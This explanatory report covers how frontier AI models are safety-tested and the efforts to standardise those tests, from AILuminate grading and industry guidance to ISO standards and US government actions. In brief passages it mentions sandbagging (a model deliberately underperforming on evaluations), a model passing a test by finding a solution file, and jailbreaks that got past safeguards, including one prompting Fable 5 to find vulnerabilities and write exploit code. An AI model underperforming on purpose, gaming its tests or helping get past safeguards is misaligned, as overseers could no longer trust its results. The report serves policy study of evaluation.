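# Standardised safety testing for AI: proposals, precedents and the problem of agreeing on tests

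## What is a safety test for an AI system, and what would a standard one fix?

A safety test for an AI system, which researchers call an evaluation, is a structured test of what the system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Most of the public argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers test them before release (pre-deployment testing), and outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, sometimes test them too. Each developer largely decides for itself what to test and how. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, describes this testing as voluntary and without standardised coordination across the industry. Press reports in early December 2026 described a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic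 for a joint standards body. Any such plan has to settle which parts of a test would be the same for every developer.

### What evaluations measure

Much frontier testing checks whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A low score on these tests is reassuring. ITU points out that developers are checking for abilities they hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a system is safe or reliable.

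A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way without being asked, such as deceiving its user or acting outside its instructions. Testers put the model in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The count depends heavily on the situations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that different evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results because of simple features of the experimental design.

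Testers also attack a model's safeguards, the measures that limit harm from it, such as refusal training, filters or restricted access. They pose as malicious users and look for wording or tricks that get the model to give a forbidden answer.

A good result on one of these properties is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A model may be able to write working attack code and never do so unprompted, yet give the code to anyone who presents the request as a school exercise. Shared guidance also covers these properties unevenly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, covers capability but not the effectiveness of new safeguards or the alignment of models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a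 group of nine countries and the European Union, also deals mostly with capability and excludes safeguard and propensity tests from its scope. A common process based on existing guidance would therefore start with capability.

### One hacking test, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help an amateur break into company networks. The figures in this example are invented, but testers face all the choices it describes.

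The developer, usually with outside experts, first describes the threat: who attacks, with what skill and money, and what damage follows. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) begins its advice to evaluators with the link between the threat and the design of the test. This link matters because an amateur with a laptop and a state intelligence service call for different tests.

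The imagined developer must next choose the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests at several levels of directness. The one that takes the fewest resources compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe enough. A more direct test targets a bottleneck, a skill that experts think stands between the attacker and serious harm. The most direct test simulates a large part of the attack from beginning to end and measures how much the success rate rises with access to the model. The developer chooses to test a bottleneck and collects 200 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable machine and retrieves a hidden string of text. These exercises reproduce only limited aspects of a real attack.

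The developer then picks which version of the model to test. A model keeps changing until launch, and methods for inferring the final version's abilities from an earlier snapshot are not yet reliable. The ordinary version would also refuse many hacking tasks, so its low score would not reflect its skill. Some developers therefore keep a "low-refusal" version for tests, assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way past the refusals.

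The model needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and sets its limits during a test. With a command line it can try an attack, read the error message and try again. A real attacker would have an internet connection, but a model given one may look up the published solution. The International Network advises evaluators to disable internet access where the task does not need it.

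The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. They rewrite prompts, have the model reason more before it answers, and use more computing power. Their effort should roughly match what an attacker could manage, so it depends on the threat. Testers must also keep the tasks they practise on separate from the tasks they report. The International Network counts failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Of the 200 exercises, the developer might explore with 5, tune on 145 and report on 50.

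A program can score this test by checking whether the model found the hidden string, but someone has to decide how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1 on every task, the expected score is 10% for one attempt and about 65% for ten. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the increase smaller. Allowing ten attempts is closer to the situation of an attacker who can retry freely, while one attempt is the fairer measure if the first failure would alert the defenders. Testers should also read the logs, because a model may have passed by finding a solution file left in the test environment, or failed because of a formatting error.

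Finally, the developer compares the score with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Developers currently set these thresholds themselves, in published policies called safety frameworks. If the threshold is 50%, the one-attempt score is well below it and the ten-attempt score of 65% is above it, though with only 50 tasks the 65% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Some frameworks require a model over the threshold to have a listed set of safeguards, while others require the developer to assess the risk again with safeguards in place before deciding on release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the practice as a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing.

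A standard could fix any of these steps, but fixing only the task list, the most obvious candidate, would achieve little. Two developers could run the same 50 exercises in good faith and still report results that nobody could compare, if one tested a model that refuses harmful requests, with no tools and a single attempt, and the other tested a low-refusal model with a command line and ten attempts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may implement and score the same benchmarks inconsistently.

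A standard that fixed every detail would also fail, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so identical wording can make for an unequal test. The International Network holds that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find out what a model is capable of. A standard for testing dangerous capabilities would do better to specify how much effort testers must make and what they must record than the wording of their prompts.

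### Standards for methods, results and organisations

AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* separates standards for testing and performance from standards for an organisation's processes. The first group can be divided further into test-method standards and result standards. A test-method standard specifies how to measure something. For the hacking test, it might require at least 50 unseen tasks, a low-refusal model, a command line and ten attempts. A result standard sets the required result, for example that the public version of a model completes no more than a given share of the tasks. A process standard covers how the company operates, such as who has authority to stop a release, what records staff keep and when they repeat a test.

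*Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a circular from the US Office of Management and Budget, also distinguishes performance standards from prescriptive ones. A performance standard states the required result but not how to reach it, while a prescriptive standard may specify the design or materials. Under the circular, US agencies should prefer performance standards where feasible. For AI, this would let developers choose between, say, refusal training and output filters, provided the model withstood the attack.

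Each kind of standard is weak on its own. If a standard requires a result without an agreed method, every developer can measure in its own favour. A standard that specifies only a method produces a measurement but doesn't set the result a model must achieve. A company can also meet a process standard and still release a dangerous model, because the standard governs how the company makes its decision without restricting what it decides. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard open to certification, is a process standard. According to ITU, it requires organisations to establish roles, risk processes and continuous improvement loops.

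Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product or organisation meets a standard. *Conformity Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the international vocabulary's definition, "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Conformity assessment includes testing, inspection and certification, and it may show that the requirements are not met. The developer can do it and declare the result, or a third party with no stake in the sale can do it.

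European Accreditation's *What is accreditation?* defines accreditation as the formal demonstration that an assessment body is competent to carry out specific assessment tasks. In the hacking example, the laboratory that runs the 50 exercises performs the conformity assessment, and an accreditation body examines whether the laboratory can run them properly and without bias. An accreditor can hardly certify a laboratory's competence at an AI test before someone has written the test down. There are also few candidates for accreditation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds a small number of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and a small number of government agencies.

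### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A company doesn't have to follow a voluntary standard unless someone with power over it requires it to. The plainest way to do this is by law. A regulator writes a rule that names the standard, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, and a company that ignores the standard then breaks the rule. Under the federal circular that applies the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, US agencies must use voluntary consensus standards in regulation and purchasing instead of their own, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical.

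The preferred standards come from bodies with an open process, a balance of interests with none dominant, due process, a route of appeal, and decisions by general agreement. A body run only by a few AI developers would have trouble meeting the balance condition. Agencies may, however, use other standards where no suitable consensus standard exists. They also keep the power to decide how much risk is acceptable, so they could adopt an industry test method and set the pass mark themselves.

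A government that buys AI systems can make the standard a condition of sale. Insurers could have a similar effect by refusing cover, or charging more for it, when a developer has no result from a recognised test. There is little evidence for the insurance route. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) lists insurance underwriting, liability law and procurement mandates among the possible drivers of independent evaluation that researchers still need to investigate.

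### Why agree on a process, and why wait

Developers benefit from low scores on the hacking test, and weak testing produces low scores. A developer that tests thoroughly may find hacking ability, and under its own framework it should then strengthen its safeguards and perhaps delay release, while a rival that tested less thoroughly releases its model. A common minimum level of testing effort would remove the rival's advantage, provided that someone checked that developers met it.

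With a standard test, results would also mean the same thing across companies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) argues that clearer triggers for safety measures would be easier for outsiders to verify and could be shared across companies, and possibly across jurisdictions. A developer could then show one set of results to several regulators. European Accreditation says accreditation is the way to get trustworthy results with the least duplication, but it is an association of accreditation bodies, so it isn't neutral.

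However, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that nobody yet knows how to create evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that a change in the prompt can shift a score significantly. Gekker and colleagues observe that the field has not agreed on what a good evaluation is. Newer systems make the problem harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that sources of variance multiply as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several agents at once.

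A standard written too early could therefore give false assurance. A low score means that these testers, with these tools, did not find the ability they were testing for. Better prompts or tools may bring it out months after launch, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests a safety margin or an expiry date for results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, took the view in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as "safe". A formal pass mark would encourage the public to treat it as that certificate. It might also become outdated between reviews, since the federal circular has agencies review the standards in their regulations every three to five years, or sooner for urgent reasons.

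Cost is the remaining concern, and the easiest to limit. Studies with human participants and domain experts take far more time than automated tests, and would burden small developers most. But the Frontier Model Forum considers a comparison with earlier models usually enough for models below the frontier. A standard could likewise reserve these studies for models that score near or above the best already assessed.

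NIST's statements differ on whether the field is ready for standardised tests. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* quotes a NIST document that lists shared testing practices among the matters "urgently needed and ready for standardization". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) says that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. A later NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), offers organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

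These positions are compatible if standardisation proceeds step by step. A binding threshold requires a settled theory of what the score predicts, but testers can already agree to record the model version, the state of its safeguards, the tools and the number of attempts without one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes publishing guidelines for such trials now and turning selected items, such as minimum reporting, into formal requirements as the field matures. Its precedent is the TOP Guidelines for open research practices, which a committee proposed in 2015 and which were substantially updated only in 2025, after thousands of journals and organisations had used them.

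## Which shared tests and technical standards already exist?

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks, or standardised tests, that researchers had published since 2018. Testers had used only 12 of them on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Developers who reported safety results mostly chose their own narrow selection of benchmarks, so outsiders could rarely compare two models. Kaiyom and colleagues, at Stanford University, responded by running the same five benchmarks on 24 models. Other organisations have since built tests with a common grade, and standards bodies have written rules for how companies manage AI risk. None of these tests or standards covers the whole process from testing a model to deciding whether to release it.

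### AILuminate, a graded test for chatbots

AILuminate comes closest to a common safety test with a common grade. It measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer when a user asks for one. MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project for comparing the speed of AI systems, developed it through a working group open to anyone. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and many universities among the organisations whose staff have taken part.

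MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the system under test as a complete chatbot, including any filters around the model and the standing instructions its developer gives it. Any change to these makes it a different system. AILuminate measures how well the refusals and filters work, whereas the hacking test required a low-refusal model.

*AILuminate* (2025), the technical paper on version 1.0, divides harmful answers into 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas or anthrax. Another five are nonviolent crimes (including fraud and hacking), defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, may be harmless in some products but not in others.

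MLCommons gives its human raters written rules for each category. An answer may describe a violent crime, but it breaks the rules if it enables, encourages or endorses one. Characters in a story may say things that the chatbot may not say in its own voice. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, raters look for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy. A wrong answer about a drug dose can therefore pass if it tells the user to consult a doctor, while a correct answer without a disclaimer fails.

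The official test has 12,000 prompts in each language, 1,000 for each hazard. Three contractors each wrote about a third of the English prompts. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about safety measures and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adjusts each attempt to the chatbot's last reply, and MLCommons acknowledges that such an attacker would get substantially more harmful answers.

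MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train a model on them. Another 12,000 prompts from the same pool are for practice, and anyone can download a tenth of those. Developers may use the practice set to look for weaknesses, but MLCommons asks them not to train on it. A system should score about the same on both sets, so a much better practice score would suggest that the developer had trained on the practice prompts. After an official test, the developer receives a grade report but no record of individual answers. This protects the prompts, but a developer that disputes its grade can't see which answers counted against it.

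Language models judge the chatbots' answers, because human raters would be slow and would make the results hard to repeat. MLCommons combines several models, since a single one might favour systems from its own developer. It trained some of them on answers labelled by a majority vote of three people. The exact set of judges is also secret, because a developer with a copy could use it to filter its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the chatbot itself was not perfectly safe.

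### Working out a grade

A system's score is the percentage of its answers that break the rules. MLCommons compares this score with a reference, which is the second-best score among openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference is 240 violating answers out of 12,000, or 2%. A new chatbot gives 150, or 1.25%. Its ratio to the reference is 1.25 ÷ 2 = 0.625, so it is graded Good. The table uses the rules that MLCommons listed on its website in June 2026.

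| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000, if the reference has 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers | 0–11 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12–119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120–360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361–720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | 721 or more |

Only Excellent has a fixed limit, and the other grades depend on the reference. If better small models came out and the reference fell to 80 violating answers, the same chatbot, still with 150, would have a ratio of 1.875 and drop to Fair. MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard. A grade therefore means little without its version and date, and MLCommons requires a company that advertises an official grade to state the language, the version, the system tested and the date it looked up the result.

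A relative grade is also generous when the reference does badly. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a sample report from a trial version in Chinese, puts the upper limit for Good at 89.5% in the weapons category. A chatbot could give violating answers to almost nine in ten prompts about indiscriminate weapons and still get a Good. It couldn't get a Poor, because three times the reference's rate is more than 100%. MLCommons labels this version a work in progress, but better prompts or judges wouldn't fix this, because a comparison with a reference gives a useful pass mark only if the reference is acceptably safe.

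Judges' errors also distort the grades. MLCommons designed the judging to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. *AILuminate* argues that comparing chatbots with reference models substantially reduces the effect on grades, since the same judges assess both. But some distortion remains. Suppose a chatbot actually gives violating answers to 0.5% of prompts and the reference to 2%. The ratio is 0.25, which earns a clear Very Good. If the judges catch all of these answers but also flag 2% of the harmless ones, the measured scores are about 2.5% and 4%. The ratio rises to 0.63 and the grade falls to Good.

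False alarms pull every ratio towards 1, which makes good and bad systems look more alike. They matter more for the Excellent grade, because that grade has no reference to offset them. A chatbot that never gave a harmful answer would still miss Excellent if the judges wrongly flagged 12 of its 12,000 answers.

### What the grades have shown so far

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English-language grades for 15 systems, all based on models from 2024. None got Excellent, four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, got Fair on its own and Good with an output filter, which supports MLCommons' decision to test whole systems.

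The French results leave out three eligible systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA. According to MLCommons, the providers of such systems had either prohibited benchmarking or asked for their results to be omitted. Whatever the reasons here, a developer that expects a bad grade has the most to gain from opting out, and it can do so because the test is voluntary. MLCommons also warns that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe, only that testing found no critical weakness.

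A companion test adds jailbreaks, which are wordings or tricks meant to get around a model's refusals. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for 39 unnamed systems. Jailbreaks lowered the grades of 35 of them, six by two grades. No system did better than Good, and under the published limits a system can get a Good while giving violating answers to up to 23.1% of prompts. MLCommons considers the error rates of the judges in this test too high for high-stakes decisions. It planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

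Each of these tests consists of one prompt and one reply, so they can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation. They also don't cover agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. MLCommons has a group working on a standard for agents.

AILuminate doesn't check whether a chatbot is useful, either, so one that refused every request could be rated Excellent. *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces an index that addresses this problem. It measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Like AILuminate, it measures a model's answers to requests, not how much damage the model could do if its refusals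 failed.

### Guidance on testing dangerous capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's report of April 2025 is about that potential for damage. It describes three levels of testing, called relative capability, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments, and explains what each can establish. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one. The developer can then argue either that the new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe, provided that the developer uses the same safeguards again.

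If a model is too capable for either argument, its developer can run a bottleneck assessment, which may show that the model still lacks a skill an attacker would need. If the model has all the necessary skills, the remaining option is a threat simulation assessment. For biological weapons, this could involve novices rehearsing the main steps of an attack with and without the model. The Forum treats this sequence as flexible, and developers may run several kinds of assessment at once.

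In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed benchmarks commonly used to compare models. They included LAB-Bench for practical tasks in biology research, WMDP for knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and SWE-bench for fixing real software problems. The Forum expected developers to replace these as models improved, because a test that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them. It also advised developers to check whether a model with a low score had deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

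The report describes good practice and doesn't require a particular method. The Forum accepts any approach that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety, and it lets each developer set its own thresholds. Two members could therefore follow the report, get the same result for the same model and still make opposite decisions about release, because one had set its threshold higher. The report was the first in a series, and the Forum planned to cover some of the missing topics, such as safeguards and third-party assessments, in later reports.

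The company Scale AI also developed a narrower test, DualChem, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale kept the questions from developers. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

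DualChem gives developers the same questions, which the Forum's report does not. But nobody can tell from a score of 67% alone how much closer a novice would get to making a chemical weapon, so someone would still have to choose a threshold. For safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a shared minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use.

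### Formal standards and checkable criteria

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write most formal international AI standards. Under their 2023 process standard, ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can certify a developer without anyone running a particular test on a particular model.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is more relevant because it deals with testing itself. Part 2, which ISO published in 2025, adapts an established series of software-testing standards to AI systems in general. It gives developers a vocabulary and a way to organise their tests, but they still have to find their own questions about hacking or weapons and decide what score is too high.

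The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU AI Act, and they released a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, for public comment in October 2025. The standards mainly concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. The most capable general-purpose models come under a separate Code of Practice. In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance, including a January 2026 draft on how to run and report automated benchmarks well, which a developer can follow whatever result it gets. NIST also runs an AI Consortium through which companies and universities contribute to its work on measurement.

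Many formal standards state duties in general terms, so two assessors may disagree about whether a company has met them. A standard might require adequate testing, for instance, whereas a requirement to log every attempt at every task would be easier to check. Newer organisations want to write criteria that are specific enough to check in this way. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has begun with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for third-party evaluations. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, also aims to turn standards into checkable criteria. Such criteria make it easier to establish whether a company complied, but whether compliance makes a model safer depends on which criteria are chosen.

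### Developers' frameworks compared with formal standards

Developers wrote their safety frameworks separately from the formal standards for managing risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two, using the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in 2025. The main standards it covers are ISO 31000, for risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

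The most important difference is in what thresholds measure. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, whereas the thresholds in developers' frameworks mostly describe what a model can do. For example, a framework might require stronger safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer that also followed a risk standard would have to estimate how many more attacks such a model would cause and how much damage they would do. It would also have to explain why the risk becomes unacceptable at 50%. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks seldom explicitly justify their thresholds. They also couldn't tell whether the different levels within a framework represented comparable amounts of risk.

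Under the standards, companies also search for risks before deciding which to analyse. The search covers possible sources of harm, the people who might be harmed and the limits of what the company knows. Most companies' frameworks start from a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, although Meta's provides for workshops with outside experts to look for new ones. A fixed list is easier to turn into a common test, but developers may not look for risks outside it.

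Another difference is whether risk is assessed again after safeguards are added. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of safety standards, treats risk assessment as a cycle, with one assessment before safeguards and another after. Ziosi and colleagues found that only some frameworks, including Microsoft's, distinguish between the two. Without the second assessment, a developer knows that it has added its listed safeguards but not whether they were enough.

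The frameworks are ahead of the risk standards on several points. Anthropic and Microsoft begin with a limited test and run a deeper one if the first shows warning signs, which saves effort on weaker models. Google tries to equip a model with the kind of tools others are likely to add, so that the test reflects the products people will build. Some frameworks provide for outside testing, which risk standards rarely mention, and for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards don't explicitly address.

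Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the frameworks' specific tests with the more systematic approach of the formal documents. Their case is strong for requirements that a developer can easily meet, such as naming who makes decisions or recording the reasons for them. The standards also require estimates of likelihood, which are harder to produce because nobody has long records of attacks carried out with the help of frontier models. A developer's estimate would probably be little more than expert opinion, but publishing it would still be useful because outsiders could then challenge the reasoning behind a threshold.

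### Why formal standards take years

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from the first proposal to publication. Most of the work is getting agreement. National standards bodies vote on whether to start and nominate experts to write and revise a draft. ISO's wider membership then votes and comments on the draft, and the committee has to address the comments. This makes it difficult for one company or country to write rules that suit only itself.

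Standards bodies are also slow to revise their standards. Ziosi and colleagues report that ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC reviews its own every three to 12 years. Developers release several generations of models in five years. A list of hacking tasks in a formal standard would probably become too easy, or irrelevant to current attacks, long before its first review.

Standards bodies can publish sooner by issuing a technical specification, as ISO did for Part 2 of the 42119 series. The responsible committee must approve the text, but ISO's wider membership doesn't vote on it. ISO uses this form for subjects that are still developing or on which full agreement isn't yet possible. Developers get a specification to work with earlier, but fewer countries have had a say in it.

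The AILuminate benchmark was developed outside the formal standards system. Its working group was open to everyone, but most members were researchers and engineers. *AILuminate* acknowledges that there was no public comment period, although such periods are common when organisations write global policies. An international team wrote the prompts and judging rules, but in American English and in line with US cultural norms. If a government made an AILuminate grade a legal requirement, it would also adopt choices such as accepting wrong medical advice that carries a disclaimer. Doctors and patients outside the working group had no formal opportunity to object to this.

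Other documents, including developers' own frameworks, change continually and are often called living documents. A developer can respond quickly to a new danger, but it can also relax a requirement without anyone else's consent. Frequent changes also make results harder to compare, since two models tested a year apart may have faced different questions and limits.

One compromise would be to put the slow-changing parts of a test, such as what testers must record and who may see it, into a formal standard. The standard could then refer to a set of tasks that a smaller body updates every few months. This would keep the tasks current, but that body would have a large influence on which models passed, and the wider membership would have no vote on its choices.

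## What do governments test or require so far?

Governments test frontier models mostly by agreement with the developers. The United States and Britain have institutes that examine models before release, but neither can stop a release. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls to restrict one company's newest models and asked a second company to limit a launch. The European Union has made model evaluation a legal duty but hasn't set a pass mark. China sets numerical pass marks for the content of a chatbot's answers, but not for dangerous capabilities.

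### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI tests models under a separate agreement with each developer. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By that date it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluations before public release, assessments after it and joint research.

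Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards, like the low-refusal model in the hacking example. Experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers could use secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that a company's own staff may not have.

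CAISI also tests safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI each examined several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen its defences.

NIST says the agreements inform the government about what AI can do and lead to voluntary product improvements. The announcement doesn't include a common set of tests for the five developers or a score above which a model shouldn't be released. If a developer mentions that CAISI has tested its model, outsiders still don't know whether the model did well.

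### The June order and the August framework

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave pre-release testing a larger role. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

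Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government.

The order covers models whose hacking ability reaches a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted, through the director of NIST. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes covered models more broadly, as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced. But under the order's own terms, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor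 at hacking would not be covered.

A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government also choose partners for early access together, to make critical infrastructure more secure. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against leaks by insiders.

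The 30 days come before a model's release to selected early users, not before its public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have access from 1 September. The order doesn't limit how long those companies may have the model before everyone else, so the public launch could come a week or three months later.

The order attaches no penalty or restriction to a high score. The threshold decides which models enter the early-access scheme, and a model that is good at finding weaknesses is also useful to defenders. In the same order, Trump tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate, and sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. The order states that nothing in its section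 on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

The White House completed its framework for testing AI models' offensive hacking ability by the deadline at the start of August, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests are voluntary and take place before a model's wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration declined to publish the framework and that several senators have written to ask for information about it.

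The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, as MLCommons does with its official prompts, but not the consequences of a high score. Knowing the consequences in advance would not help a developer cheat on the test, and it would let the developer prepare the necessary safeguards before launch.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government had intervened in two releases before it finished the framework. The first intervention concerned Anthropic, which released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

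Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says this is the first known time the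 US has used such powers in this way. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic says the letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The dispute was therefore about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

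Anthropic then ran its own tests, which it describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

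Whether Fable 5 failed depends on what counts as a safeguard failure. It failed if any successful bypass counts. Anthropic argues that every other model would fail that standard too, because no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, and that applying it would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If a bypass counts only when it gives an attacker a new ability, Fable 5 passed on Anthropic's evidence. This second standard, like AILuminate's relative grades, is less strict when the comparison models are less safe. Anthropic says the government's letter didn't set out either standard.

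Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, to stop the reported technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department restricted the model.

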